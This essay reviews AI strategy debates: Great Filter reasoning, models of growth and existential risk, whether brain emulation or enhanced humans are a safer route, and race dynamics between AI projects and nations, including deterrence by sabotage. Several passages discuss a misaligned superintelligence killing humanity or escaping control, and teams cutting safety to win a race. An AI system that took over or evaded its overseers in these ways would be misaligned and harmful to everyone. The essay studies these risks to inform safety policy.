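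One form of anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we exist as observers, suggests that the filter lies ahead. If most civilisations get as far as ours and then die, there will be far more observers at our stage than if hardly any get this far. But a misaligned superintelligence that spread through space would be as visible as a civilisation that did the same. Nobody has seen one, so AI of this kind is probably not the filter. The filter would then be some other danger, probably one that strikes before superintelligence, and perhaps one that nobody has thought of. If so, Bostrom was wrong to treat the state risks of the world before AI as small, and his case against faster hardware progress is much weaker.

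Readers in the group pointed out that an AI could kill everyone on its planet and then stay there, so seeing no sign of other civilisations does not rule out AI as the filter. They added that an aligned AI might choose to leave other star systems alone. One reader thought the known dangers combined were nowhere near deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, and took this as evidence that the filter is behind us. Another thought the hard step was probably the appearance of cells.

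Even if the filter lies ahead, it is a weak reason to hurry. Suppose it lets only one civilisation in a million survive the next century. That would be a hazard of nearly 14% a year, and with a 50% AI risk Binder's rule would favour launching at once. But if civilisations at our stage could escape the filter by launching, about half of those that tried would survive, and their descendants ought to be visible. An empty sky would then suggest that the filter nearly always strikes before anyone can build a superintelligence, or that a superintelligence does not stop it. In either case, building one a few years earlier would rarely help. One reader who accepted most of Amodei's argument wanted to accelerate self-replicating space robots instead of AI, reasoning that they would leave something of our civilisation in space whatever happened on Earth.

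### Growth as a way out of danger

Binder's example allows only superintelligence to reduce the background hazard. Economic growth might reduce it too. In the first draft of his model, Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, divided the economy into a sector that makes consumer goods and a sector that makes safety, such as laboratory protection and more reliable locks for nuclear weapons. The yearly hazard is

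δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is total consumption, H is total safety output and δ̄ is a constant. The exponent ε sets how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β how strongly safety lowers it. If both sectors double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). With ε at 1.2 and β at 1, it rises by about 15%, so a society that always spends the same share on safety becomes more dangerous as it grows.

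A richer society has reason to raise that share. As people get richer, they gain less from buying more, so staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes worth more by comparison. In the model, they move workers and scientists into safety even though they are impatient and care only about themselves. The hazard therefore rises while society is fairly poor and falls once it is rich. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have used it to describe pollution. Aschenbrenner uses it to explain the idea, which he credits to Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit, that humanity is passing through a "time of perils". Faster growth raises the hazard at first but gets people through the dangerous period sooner. However, if ε is too far above β, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed.

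In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a simpler model that needs no assumptions about what people choose to buy. The hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, and civilisation passes through each level of technology once, so moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. If a stretch of development has a hazard of 0.3% a year, crossing it in 40 years carries a total risk of about 11%, and crossing it in 20 years about 6%. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe comes eventually at any speed. Permanent stagnation also ends in catastrophe. They imagine a shock that returned the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster.

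They then add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the hazard. With their chosen numbers, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and civilisation's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument also depends on every source of safety speeding up along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that depends only on time, falling in proportion to 1/(1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows as a power of 1 + t with an exponent below 1, the total risk stays finite and civilisation may survive. If the exponent is above 1, the chance of survival is zero. Yudkowsky's serial insights are a safety factor of this kind, because growth does not shorten the years they take.

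### Whether the safety arrives in time

A reader of Aschenbrenner's 2019 post asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when people worried about AI usually think 20 to 100 years ahead. The reader noted that faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely over the first hundred years. Another participant replied that different parameters could shorten the curve's timescale to decades, but conceded that the long-term benefits of growth would never materialise if AI came within 50 to 100 years.

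The 2024 simulation has the same difficulty. It starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the hazard begins to fall about a hundred years later, around 2049. Until then the planner gives up nothing for safety, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves call potentially unappealing. A ten-year leap from 2024 would make the world about 22% richer, and the hazard would begin to fall in roughly 2039. If superintelligence is launched before then, the extra wealth will have made the world no safer by the time of the launch.

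The participant who made the concession had a better defence of growth, which was that the total effort put into safety matters more than the number of years available. A poor, reckless world could waste the extra years, while a richer one might be more careful at the decisive moment. This is plausible, but it requires the richer world to spend its money on AI safety in particular, and soon. In Binder's example, with a hazard of 0.1%, launching after 10 years instead of 20 cuts the chance of ending up safe from 92% to 82%. This ten-point drop is much larger than the 0.7 points that Trammell and Aschenbrenner get from their ten-year leap, although the two models are too different for an exact comparison.

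If people must pass through a peak in risk, and the danger adds up each year they spend there, a higher peak is a stronger reason to move quickly. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested instead that the argument for growth fails if the peak is high enough, as it might be with AI. That objection works if people can stop before the peak or use the extra time to lower it. The commenter had the second possibility in mind and proposed spending a larger share of resources on safety while leaving growth alone.

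Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that policy is optimal by the standards of an impatient planner. Another reader of the 2019 post observed that competing countries may fall well short of that, and the 2024 paper accepts that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. In the paper's simulation, growth makes the world safer largely by bringing forward the day when people severely restrict dangerous technologies, so the paper is not a case against regulation.

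### Meeting the same dangers sooner

Another objection to the growth argument is that acceleration only changes when dangers arrive. In the discussion of the 2019 post, a reader recalled Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball destroys civilisation. Drawing faster brings the black ball sooner without making it less likely. The reader compared this to asking whether running through rain keeps you drier. Running helps if the rain is falling, because you spend less time under it, but if the drops hung motionless in the air, you would hit as many running as walking.

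State risk builds up with the time spent in a dangerous period, while transition risk comes from the steps of development themselves, however long they take. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper covers both by letting the yearly hazard also depend on the speed of development, raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves its duration, so the total risk stays the same. For example, ten experiments that each carry a 1% risk leave about a 90% chance of survival whether they take five years or ten. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard and halves its duration, so the total risk doubles. If ζ is below 1, going faster reduces the total risk.

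The Faster, Please! newsletter article *AI acceleration*, which discusses the 2024 paper, overlooks this difference. It argues that if reaching safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of twenty reduces exposure to AI risk. That is right if the danger arises during the years between steps, but going faster avoids none of the danger from the steps themselves, such as launching a more powerful system.

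For AI, ζ could be above or below 1. Protection that covers many experiments at once lowers ζ by making speed less dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which helps equally however many laboratories are at work. But developers who launch a new system before they understand the last one lose the chance to correct their mistakes, which pushes ζ above 1. This second effect is probably stronger as long as safety research depends on studying each generation of models.

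If speed made no difference to the transition risks, acceleration would still reduce state risk somewhat, so the objection doesn't by itself make hurrying dangerous. But Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, argues that the benefit of faster progress depends on whether it also brings forward humanity's end. If everything happens a year sooner, including the end, people lose a year of life at today's standard and get nothing in return. How much that loss matters depends on what the long-run future is worth.

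Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business newsletter 2PM, adds that this rate can be finite, because faster growth may add more transition risk than it removes in state risk. 2PM nevertheless tells executives that risk is something to outrun. The risk-minimising rate is also an average over all technology, and the 2024 paper accepts that differential technological development may reduce the danger from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research together.

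## Whether brain emulation or enhanced humans would be a safer route

As an alternative to hurrying or waiting, some people have proposed reaching superhuman ability through human minds before anyone builds superintelligent AI. This could be done by copying brains into software or by making living people more intelligent. They hope that these minds would have human values and would work on AI safety better than today's researchers can.

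### What an emulation would offer

A whole brain emulation requires a detailed scan of one person's brain, a theory of how neurons behave, and computers large enough to run the result. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation with the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if you asked it about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would reproduce the processes that led the person to write the diary, so it could recall the memory or report that it was gone.

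Brain emulation is strategically attractive because it could give a leading project more time to think before its rivals catch up. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, notes that the United States was about four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If a project with that lead ran emulations at a thousand times human speed, they could do 4,000 years of thinking in those four years. That would help even with safety work that depends on a long chain of insights. The project could also test an emulated person repeatedly from the same saved state and choose carefully which tasks to trust them with.

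In his 2014 book, Bostrom examined three arguments that emulations would be safer than AI, and doubted each of them. One is that people understand human behaviour better than they understand AI. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, he replied that this knowledge reveals little about modified emulations, and that engineers can design AI to be understandable. The second point is weaker now, since today's leading AI systems learn from data and nobody plans their inner workings. Still, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo, researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have put much more work into testing it.

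Another claim is that emulations would inherit human values. Bostrom answered that humans are often not very nice, and that copying someone's values may take a more exact emulation than copying their useful skills. In support of the second point, the memo notes that scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds over a few seconds, but not how it changes over hours and days as a person learns. Drugs, lost sleep and small genetic differences all affect those slower changes, and can alter mood, memory and personality. An emulation that got the rules for these changes slightly wrong might therefore be "effectively drunk or insane". The first volunteers may also be unusually reckless, because scanning would destroy their brains.

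The remaining claim is that emulations would bring a slower rise in machine intelligence. Bostrom found it unclear why they should. Possible reasons are that emulations might use computers inefficiently, which would leave less of a hardware overhang, or that they might be faster and more numerous than people but not much cleverer. He also had mixed feelings about a slower rise because it would make control easier but rival powers more likely. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, is more confident. He argues that the brain is so tangled that improving an emulation would be slow, and that billions of human-level minds already exist without any one of them having taken over the world. The second point is reassuring about a single emulation running at human speed, but much less so about a million copies of one person thinking a thousand times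 as fast.

Such speeds may not be achievable, which would remove that danger but also most of Salamon's 4,000 years. According to the memo, one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and could run at about five times human speed. The chips must update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all of them must finish one step before starting the next. At ten times human speed, each step could take at most 10 microseconds, but the neuron calculations alone take about 11. At five times human speed, a four-year lead provides 20 years of thinking. Each hour of that thinking would cost about $8,000, 40 times as much as hiring an expert.

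### Two transitions instead of one

Humanity could not simply stop at emulation. Salamon argues that if human researchers can design superintelligent AI, emulated researchers can design it faster. Humanity would then face two dangerous transitions, one when emulations arrive and another when somebody builds AI without the brain's limitations.

Emulation could halve the risk from AI and still barely reduce the total risk, because it adds a risk of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that AI built directly carries a 30% risk of existential catastrophe, while emulation carries a 15% risk and AI built afterwards with the emulations' help also carries 15%. The chance of surviving both transitions is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, so the emulation route has a total risk of about 28%, only about two percentage points lower than building AI directly. If emulation's risk stayed at 15% but the later AI's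 risk were above about 17.6%, the emulation route would be more dangerous.

Bostrom had several reasons to expect AI to be safer if brain emulation came first. With many fast emulations already at work, AI's arrival would change the world less abruptly, and controlling a mind is probably easier if it isn't very different from one's own. The leading emulation project might also extend its lead and then develop AI with little interference from rivals. He concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but its effect is unclear once the second is included.

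Eth thinks it would be better to develop emulation first. He argues that if people choose intelligent and ethical candidates, the resulting emulations are the ones who should be working on AI, and if they can't make it safe, ordinary humans are even less likely to. That is a good argument about ability, but the emulations would also need enough time, and employers who let them spend it on safety. Eth draws on *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy where emulations do nearly all the work. Hanson expects them to be more patient than most people and to make fewer mistakes. But he also expects fiercer competition than today's, with firms copying the most profitable emulations, and a firm under that pressure might treat AI safety as optional. Some people fear that such a future could be worse than extinction.

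### Brain-inspired AI as a by-product

Research on brain emulation may produce neuromorphic AI before it produces an emulation. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. Salamon notes that the main inputs to emulation research, which are computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, also help people build neuromorphic AI. Salamon was least certain about whether anyone could speed up emulation more than neuromorphic AI.

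Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three kinds, and Eth illustrates why with a J-shaped curve. AI designed from scratch might be orderly enough for engineers to give it the goals they want. As designs become more like the brain, they get messier and expected safety falls. Expected safety rises again only when the design copies the brain closely enough to include compassion and the rest of human values.

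To see what this does to the earlier example, suppose that brain-inspired AI carries a 40% risk. If a push for emulation succeeds with probability q and otherwise produces brain-inspired AI, the total risk is 0.2775q + 0.40(1 − q). That is lower than the 30% risk of building AI directly only if q is above about 82%. The required success rate depends heavily on how much emulations would improve the safety of later AI:

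| Risk from AI built after emulation | Total risk of the emulation route | Emulation must follow in more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 48% of cases |
| 10% | 24% | 61% of cases |
| 15% | 28% | 82% of cases |
| 20% | 32% | no success rate is enough |

If a push produces neither emulation nor brain-inspired AI, the risk stays at 30%, so such failures don't affect the comparison. With the 15% figures, true emulation has to be about 4.4 times as likely as brain-inspired AI.

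The 40% figure is the easiest to dispute. Eth's curve starts from an orderly, carefully designed AI, but the systems that companies are now racing to improve are messy too. If brain-inspired AI would be no more dangerous than these systems, the only harm from creating it as a by-product would be that powerful AI might arrive sooner.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay, makes the fullest argument that the by-product is likely. According to the essay, a complete emulation would be extremely valuable, but solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be bad for the world, and most projects that made progress would end up in that range. Before a project had a working person in a computer, it would acquire accurate models of neurons, partial copies of brain regions, and the tools to make more of them. AI developers could combine any of these with their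 own methods, and a project that needed so many people for so many years would be unlikely to keep them secret.

Using machine learning to fill the gaps would make matters worse. Training a system to be useful is easier than training it to work like a human brain, so each gap filled this way tends to make the copy more capable without making it more human. The copy might behave like a person for thirty seconds, then gradually become less human as it learned in ways no human does.

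Investors are already putting plenty of money into brain-inspired AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Flourish raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. It wants to build models that use much less power than large language models. A firm like this would have good reason to use any findings that emulation researchers published.

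The LessWrong memo estimates that every $100 million spent on emulation research would bring AI forward by about a day. The estimate relies on a guess that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress. Since $100 million is about 7% of annual world spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, it would advance AI by 0.03 × 0.07 of a year, or about 18 hours. Even if neuroscience had a 20% chance each decade of a breakthrough that brought AI forward by five years, which the memo considers generous, the same method gives less than three days.

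The memo and the essay are more compatible than they seem. An average grant of $100 million would hardly bring anyone closer to a working emulation of a human brain, so it would do little harm or good. The essay's warning is about projects that get close, so anyone who funds emulation expecting it to succeed should worry about the by-product more than the memo's average suggests.

Funders might reduce both risks by choosing carefully which kinds of brain research to support. Eth argues that brain-inspired AI depends more on understanding concepts, while emulation depends more on knowing details, and he recommends tiny probes that could record activity inside living neurons. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 for mapping the brain's connections, partly because a map could help explain where human social instincts such as compassion come from. The essay concedes that mapping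 might be an exception to its case, as long as nobody tries to work out how the brain learns.

### How far brain mapping has come

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Yet the cost of reconstructing one neuron and its connections has fallen from about $16,500 in the first map of a worm's nervous system to roughly $100 in recent projects on zebrafish larvae. *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map by Google, the Janelia research campus and partners. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as a seamless map of a single fly's brain and nerve cord, and Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that it contains 166,000 neurons.

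A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and mapping them at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion. A mouse brain has 70 million. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that checking the automated tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. AI is getting better at the tracing, so the cost of checking it could fall quickly.

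An emulation needs more than a wiring map. Scientists have had a complete map for the worm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades, but they still cannot emulate the animal faithfully. Most maps lack the chemical detail that determines how strongly one neuron affects another. Nobody has recorded every individual signal from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at the same time, either. Such a recording would help test whether an emulation behaves as the brain does.

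The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away. The LessWrong memo quotes Schons's guess that the first emulation might come by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars, but could easily take another 20 to 50 years. The memo's author expects AI to match human abilities well before that, probably within five to ten years.

Advanced AI could then help finish emulating a human brain, but some steps would still take months. Lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and a careful team would scan and emulate a mouse brain before attempting a human scan, which destroys the brain. The memo's estimate is six months if nearly everything goes right, and more than a year otherwise. By then, companies could have built AI far beyond human level.

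Emulation could therefore still come before superintelligence if governments stopped AI development and kept it stopped while others built emulations. The memo estimates the value of early funding in that case. Spending $100 million now might make emulations available 0.3 months sooner, which matters only if the moratorium would have collapsed during those 0.3 months. If the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and emulations take 12 months to build, the probability of this is about 0.3h × e^(−12h). That probability is at most about 0.9%, when h is 1/12.

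The memo uses 0.3% instead, because the timing is unlikely to be so convenient. It then assumes a 10% chance of a moratorium and a 10% chance that emulations turn out to be useful, or 1% for both, and a 10-point cut in existential risk if emulations arrive in time. Multiplying 0.3%, 1% and 10% gives a reduction of about three in a million. Someone who put the chances of a moratorium and of useful emulations at 50% each would get a result 25 times as large, or about 1 in 13,000. That could be worth $100 million to a funder who cares about existential risk, so the case against funding depends a good deal on those two guesses.

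### Making people smarter

Enhancing living people would avoid having to put any of the brain's abilities into software. Wei Dai, who doubted in 2011 that humans were clever enough to build safe AI, suggested using cloning or embryo selection (choosing among embryos by their genes) to produce more geniuses, and delaying AI until they had grown up. Dai also guessed that the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly AI rises with the builders' intelligence up to a point and then falls, because people below some level cannot build one and people far above it can avoid the mistake. If so, a small enhancement could make more people able to build dangerous AI before anyone can build safe AI.

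Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was less hopeful in 2013. He doubted that Friendly AI would require a large team with IQs above 200 while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build unfriendly AI by trial and error, though he took the possibility seriously. He thought researchers in the lower range could solve the Friendly AI problem in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and were not in a race. He thought they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that these keep improving above an IQ of about 140.

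He also expected any powerful enhancement to spread. Safety researchers might have it to themselves only if it had a serious drawback, such as a 10% chance of cancer, that deterred everyone else. Otherwise it would speed up science and the economy as a whole, and at the time he leaned towards thinking slower growth was better for safety. One reader replied that the important question is how often a team that believes its AI is safe turns out to be right. A smarter team would presumably be right more often, and would be more likely to notice in time if it was wrong.

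Smarter researchers may help safety in a way that additional researchers cannot, by reaching each insight sooner. In the earlier example of economic growth, doubling the speed of ordinary work made safety finish second because extra resources could not shorten 12 years of the safety work. If enhancement doubled the speed of ordinary work, safety would finish first as long as enhanced researchers also got through those 12 years at least 1.7 times as fast. Nobody knows whether they would, and many of the cleverest might prefer to work for an AI company.

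A ban on superintelligence would change this comparison, because enhanced researchers could not legally use their abilities to build it first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for such a ban in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest using the time to make humans more intelligent, in the hope that smarter people could solve alignment. If this relied on embryo selection, the ban would have to last decades, since a child born in 2028 would turn 25 in 2053. Enhancing adults would be much quicker, but no known treatment makes an already able researcher substantially more intelligent.

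Waiting would also expose the world to other dangers. Suppose enhanced researchers would cut AI risk from 30% to 15% and would be ready in 25 years. If the other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, waiting raises the chance of ending up safe from 70% to 83%. If they carry a 1% chance each year, waiting lowers it from 70% to 66%. The two options are equal at just under 0.8% a year. This assumes that ordinary researchers make no progress during the 25 years. If they did, some of the benefit of waiting would come without enhancement.

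The calculation also assumes the ban holds. If it collapsed after ten years, the enhanced children would still be in primary school, and whoever restarted AI development first would have a larger hardware overhang to exploit.

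## What competition between projects does to speed and caution

Waiting for emulations, enhanced researchers or better theory works only if nobody else builds superintelligence in the meantime, so even a careful project has a reason to hurry. Suppose a careful project would run a 10% risk of catastrophe at its own pace, a careless rival would run a 40% risk, and each is equally likely to finish first. The total risk is 25%. If hurrying doubles the careful project's own risk to 20% but raises its chance of winning to 80%, the total risk falls slightly, to 24% (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40%).

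The gain disappears if the rival responds by hurrying too. If that restores even odds and raises the rival's risk to 50%, the total risk is 35%, ten percentage points higher than if neither had hurried. The argument also works only for a project that really is more careful than its rival, and every project has a motive to believe that it is.

### Friendly projects and total tech wars

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about races between AI projects on a shared blog in 2008, in posts collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson distinguished a friendly product, an AI that does not turn on its makers, from a friendly project, whose winners treat the losers decently. Yudkowsky worried mostly about the product, while Hanson worried that talk of an AI taking over the world would make projects unfriendly. He wrote that a total war exists exactly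 when any substantial group believes it exists, so people who describe AI as a prize for one winner give everyone else a reason to race. He preferred firms that seek ordinary profits and depend on one another, and noted that firms with large stakes in each other care less about who wins.

Yudkowsky argued that whether one project pulls far ahead depends on the technology, regardless of what people say about it. If progress is smooth, no project gets far ahead, even when projects keep secrets. If progress is steeper, one project will dominate unless they all share what they know, and in that case expectations can be self-fulfilling. But if progress comes in sudden jumps, as he thought it would in AI, one more discovery can give the project that makes it the option of taking over, even if every project had shared everything until the day before.

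Hanson agreed that if that were true and nobody could stop other people's attempts, the only reasonable strategy would be to try to be first with a friendly AI. But he found it hard to believe that an AI could go from well below human ability to far above it in less than a week. That speed was central to the dispute because one team's lead over another is usually longer than a week, so whoever started first would finish before anyone could react. Since then, AI companies have stayed fairly close together through years of fast progress, which fits Hanson's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. But people did most of the research in those years, so this is weak evidence about what happens once AI does it.

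Carl Shulman, who also took part in the debate, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands. In a 2011 abstract, Shulman and Armstrong compared an AI race with the nuclear arms race. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Gaps of several years were normal, even though the Soviet Union had help from spies and Britain had taken part in the American project. An intelligence explosion might produce many generations of weapons in a gap that long. The leader could then disarm its rivals, which a single generation of weapons probably wouldn't allow.

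Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that an accident would threaten everyone, while most of the benefit of being first would go to the winner. Each country would therefore accept more risk than is best for them all. For example, giving AI systems more computing power speeds up their research, but people can no longer follow that research in detail. Shulman and Armstrong expected the countries most optimistic or careless about risk to be more likely to take the lead.

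### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and no other team launches one. The AI succeeds with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

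A team values its own success at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. A second parameter, µ, measures how much capability counts compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, a mediocre team can win by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The winner's safety depends on what the teams know:

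- If no team knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If everyone knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

Where a formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions.

When two teams compete with µ and e both at 1, and neither knows how capable it is, both choose a safety level of 0.5. At that level, a team that cuts safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about one point. A win is worth 0.5 to the team, so it gains about half a point. But the cut also adds a point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses half a point. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team can do better by changing its choice.

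The chance of catastrophe is 50%, and each team has a 25% chance of building a successful AI. If both took full precautions, there would be no catastrophe and each team's chance of success would be 50%, so the race leaves both worse off even if they care only about their own success. But a team that took full precautions alone would win only 12.5% of the time.

Now suppose both teams know that their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.5. If e is 1, the weaker team will take any risk to win, since it gets nothing otherwise. The leader can be sure of staying in front only if it gives up no more than its lead of 0.2 for safety, so the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If e is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4. The weaker team could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe would then be less than 20%. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4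 × 0.5, or 0.2, to the weaker team, so it has no reason to take that risk.

Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, with µ at 1, the chance of catastrophe is:

| Teams | Hostility e | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

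Lower hostility always reduces the risk in this model. Hanson's idea of firms owning parts of each other is one way to lower hostility, and Armstrong and colleagues also suggest mergers, joint projects and shared discoveries. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it reduces the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only teams that know they are weak skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

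Less intuitively, a race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team has no special reason to gamble if it doesn't know it is behind, or to skimp on safety if it is leading and doesn't know a rival is close. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI developers knew almost nothing about where they stood, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now watch one another's test scores after every release, so they are much closer to the last column.

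The percentages are not forecasts. The model treats precautions purely as a cost, although customers may pay for a reliable system. It also assumes every team judges the danger correctly, while real teams have to guess. If the true risk is 30% and five teams' estimates range from 10% to 50%, the team that guessed 10% will probably hurry most.

### The case for a decisive lead

In the model, a larger lead lets the winner be more careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who developed the model of growth and existential risk, makes this central to "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He argues that with a two-month lead over China, the United States would have no margin for safety and would race through the intelligence explosion as fast as it could. With a two-year lead, it could give up part of its lead for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months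 at a critical moment or moving much of its computing power to alignment research.

Aschenbrenner thinks the leader in the race to superintelligence would gain overwhelming military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to matter as much. Such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by making it possible to find the quietest submarines. A dictator with that power could use robot police and soldiers to make his rule permanent.

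Aschenbrenner considers a treaty fanciful. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could reduce their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, cheating on a treaty could secure that lead. Aschenbrenner would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. Under the deal, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

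### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's assumptions for the sake of argument and draw the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, China would have reason to treat an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project finished. If spies could steal the results, the project would have no lead that allowed it to slow down and take more care.

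The United States could avoid a Chinese attack only if China did not understand what was at stake, did not know how far the American project had got, or believed it could win the race itself. But if China did not understand the stakes, there would be no race to win. Hiding such a large project would be very hard. And if China thought it could win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to bargain from a winning position, because China would have the strongest reason to attack just when an American victory became clear. He recognises the danger, and his offer of a deal is partly meant to prevent it.

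The same assumptions make the system harder to control. A decisive advantage requires very rapid improvement, because rivals could keep pace if AI improved gradually, and very rapid improvement leaves the least time to develop new methods of control. Katzke and Futerman add that an AI able to defeat any foreign army would also give the few people in charge of it power over their own country, so an American victory could end American democracy.

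They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p if it also holds back and 2p + (1 − p) if it races. Holding back is better when p is above one in nine, so inspections could be far from perfect and still give each side enough confidence to hold back.

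That result depends heavily on giving racing alone a value of 2. If it were worth 8, each side would need to be at least 33% confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth 12, racing would always be the better choice, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner in effect thinks that a clear American victory is worth more to the United States than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman can justify a low value only if war, loss of control and the concentration of power are likely enough to make winning worth little.

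Their paper also describes a case in which racing makes sense. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would then build. An agreement would have to bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, which requires inspectors who can tell a superintelligence project from ordinary business.

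Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about policing an agreement because a large project would need huge data centres, which satellites can see. Shulman and Armstrong were less hopeful in 2011, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, and inspections would have to be extremely intrusive. A party that cheated might also become too powerful to punish. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are doing. The companies now using AI to speed up their own research also sell AI to the public, so an inspector in 2026 would have to distinguish between these two uses of the same models.

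Inspections give countries that have agreed to hold back a reason to keep their word. This is compatible with the finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in that model have no way to agree to stop. When two countries are still racing, news that the gap is small encourages both to take less care over safety.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect countries to attack one another's projects, but they think the threat could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, perhaps first by secretly spoiling its training runs and, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. The idea of attacking a rival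 before it becomes too strong has precedents. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

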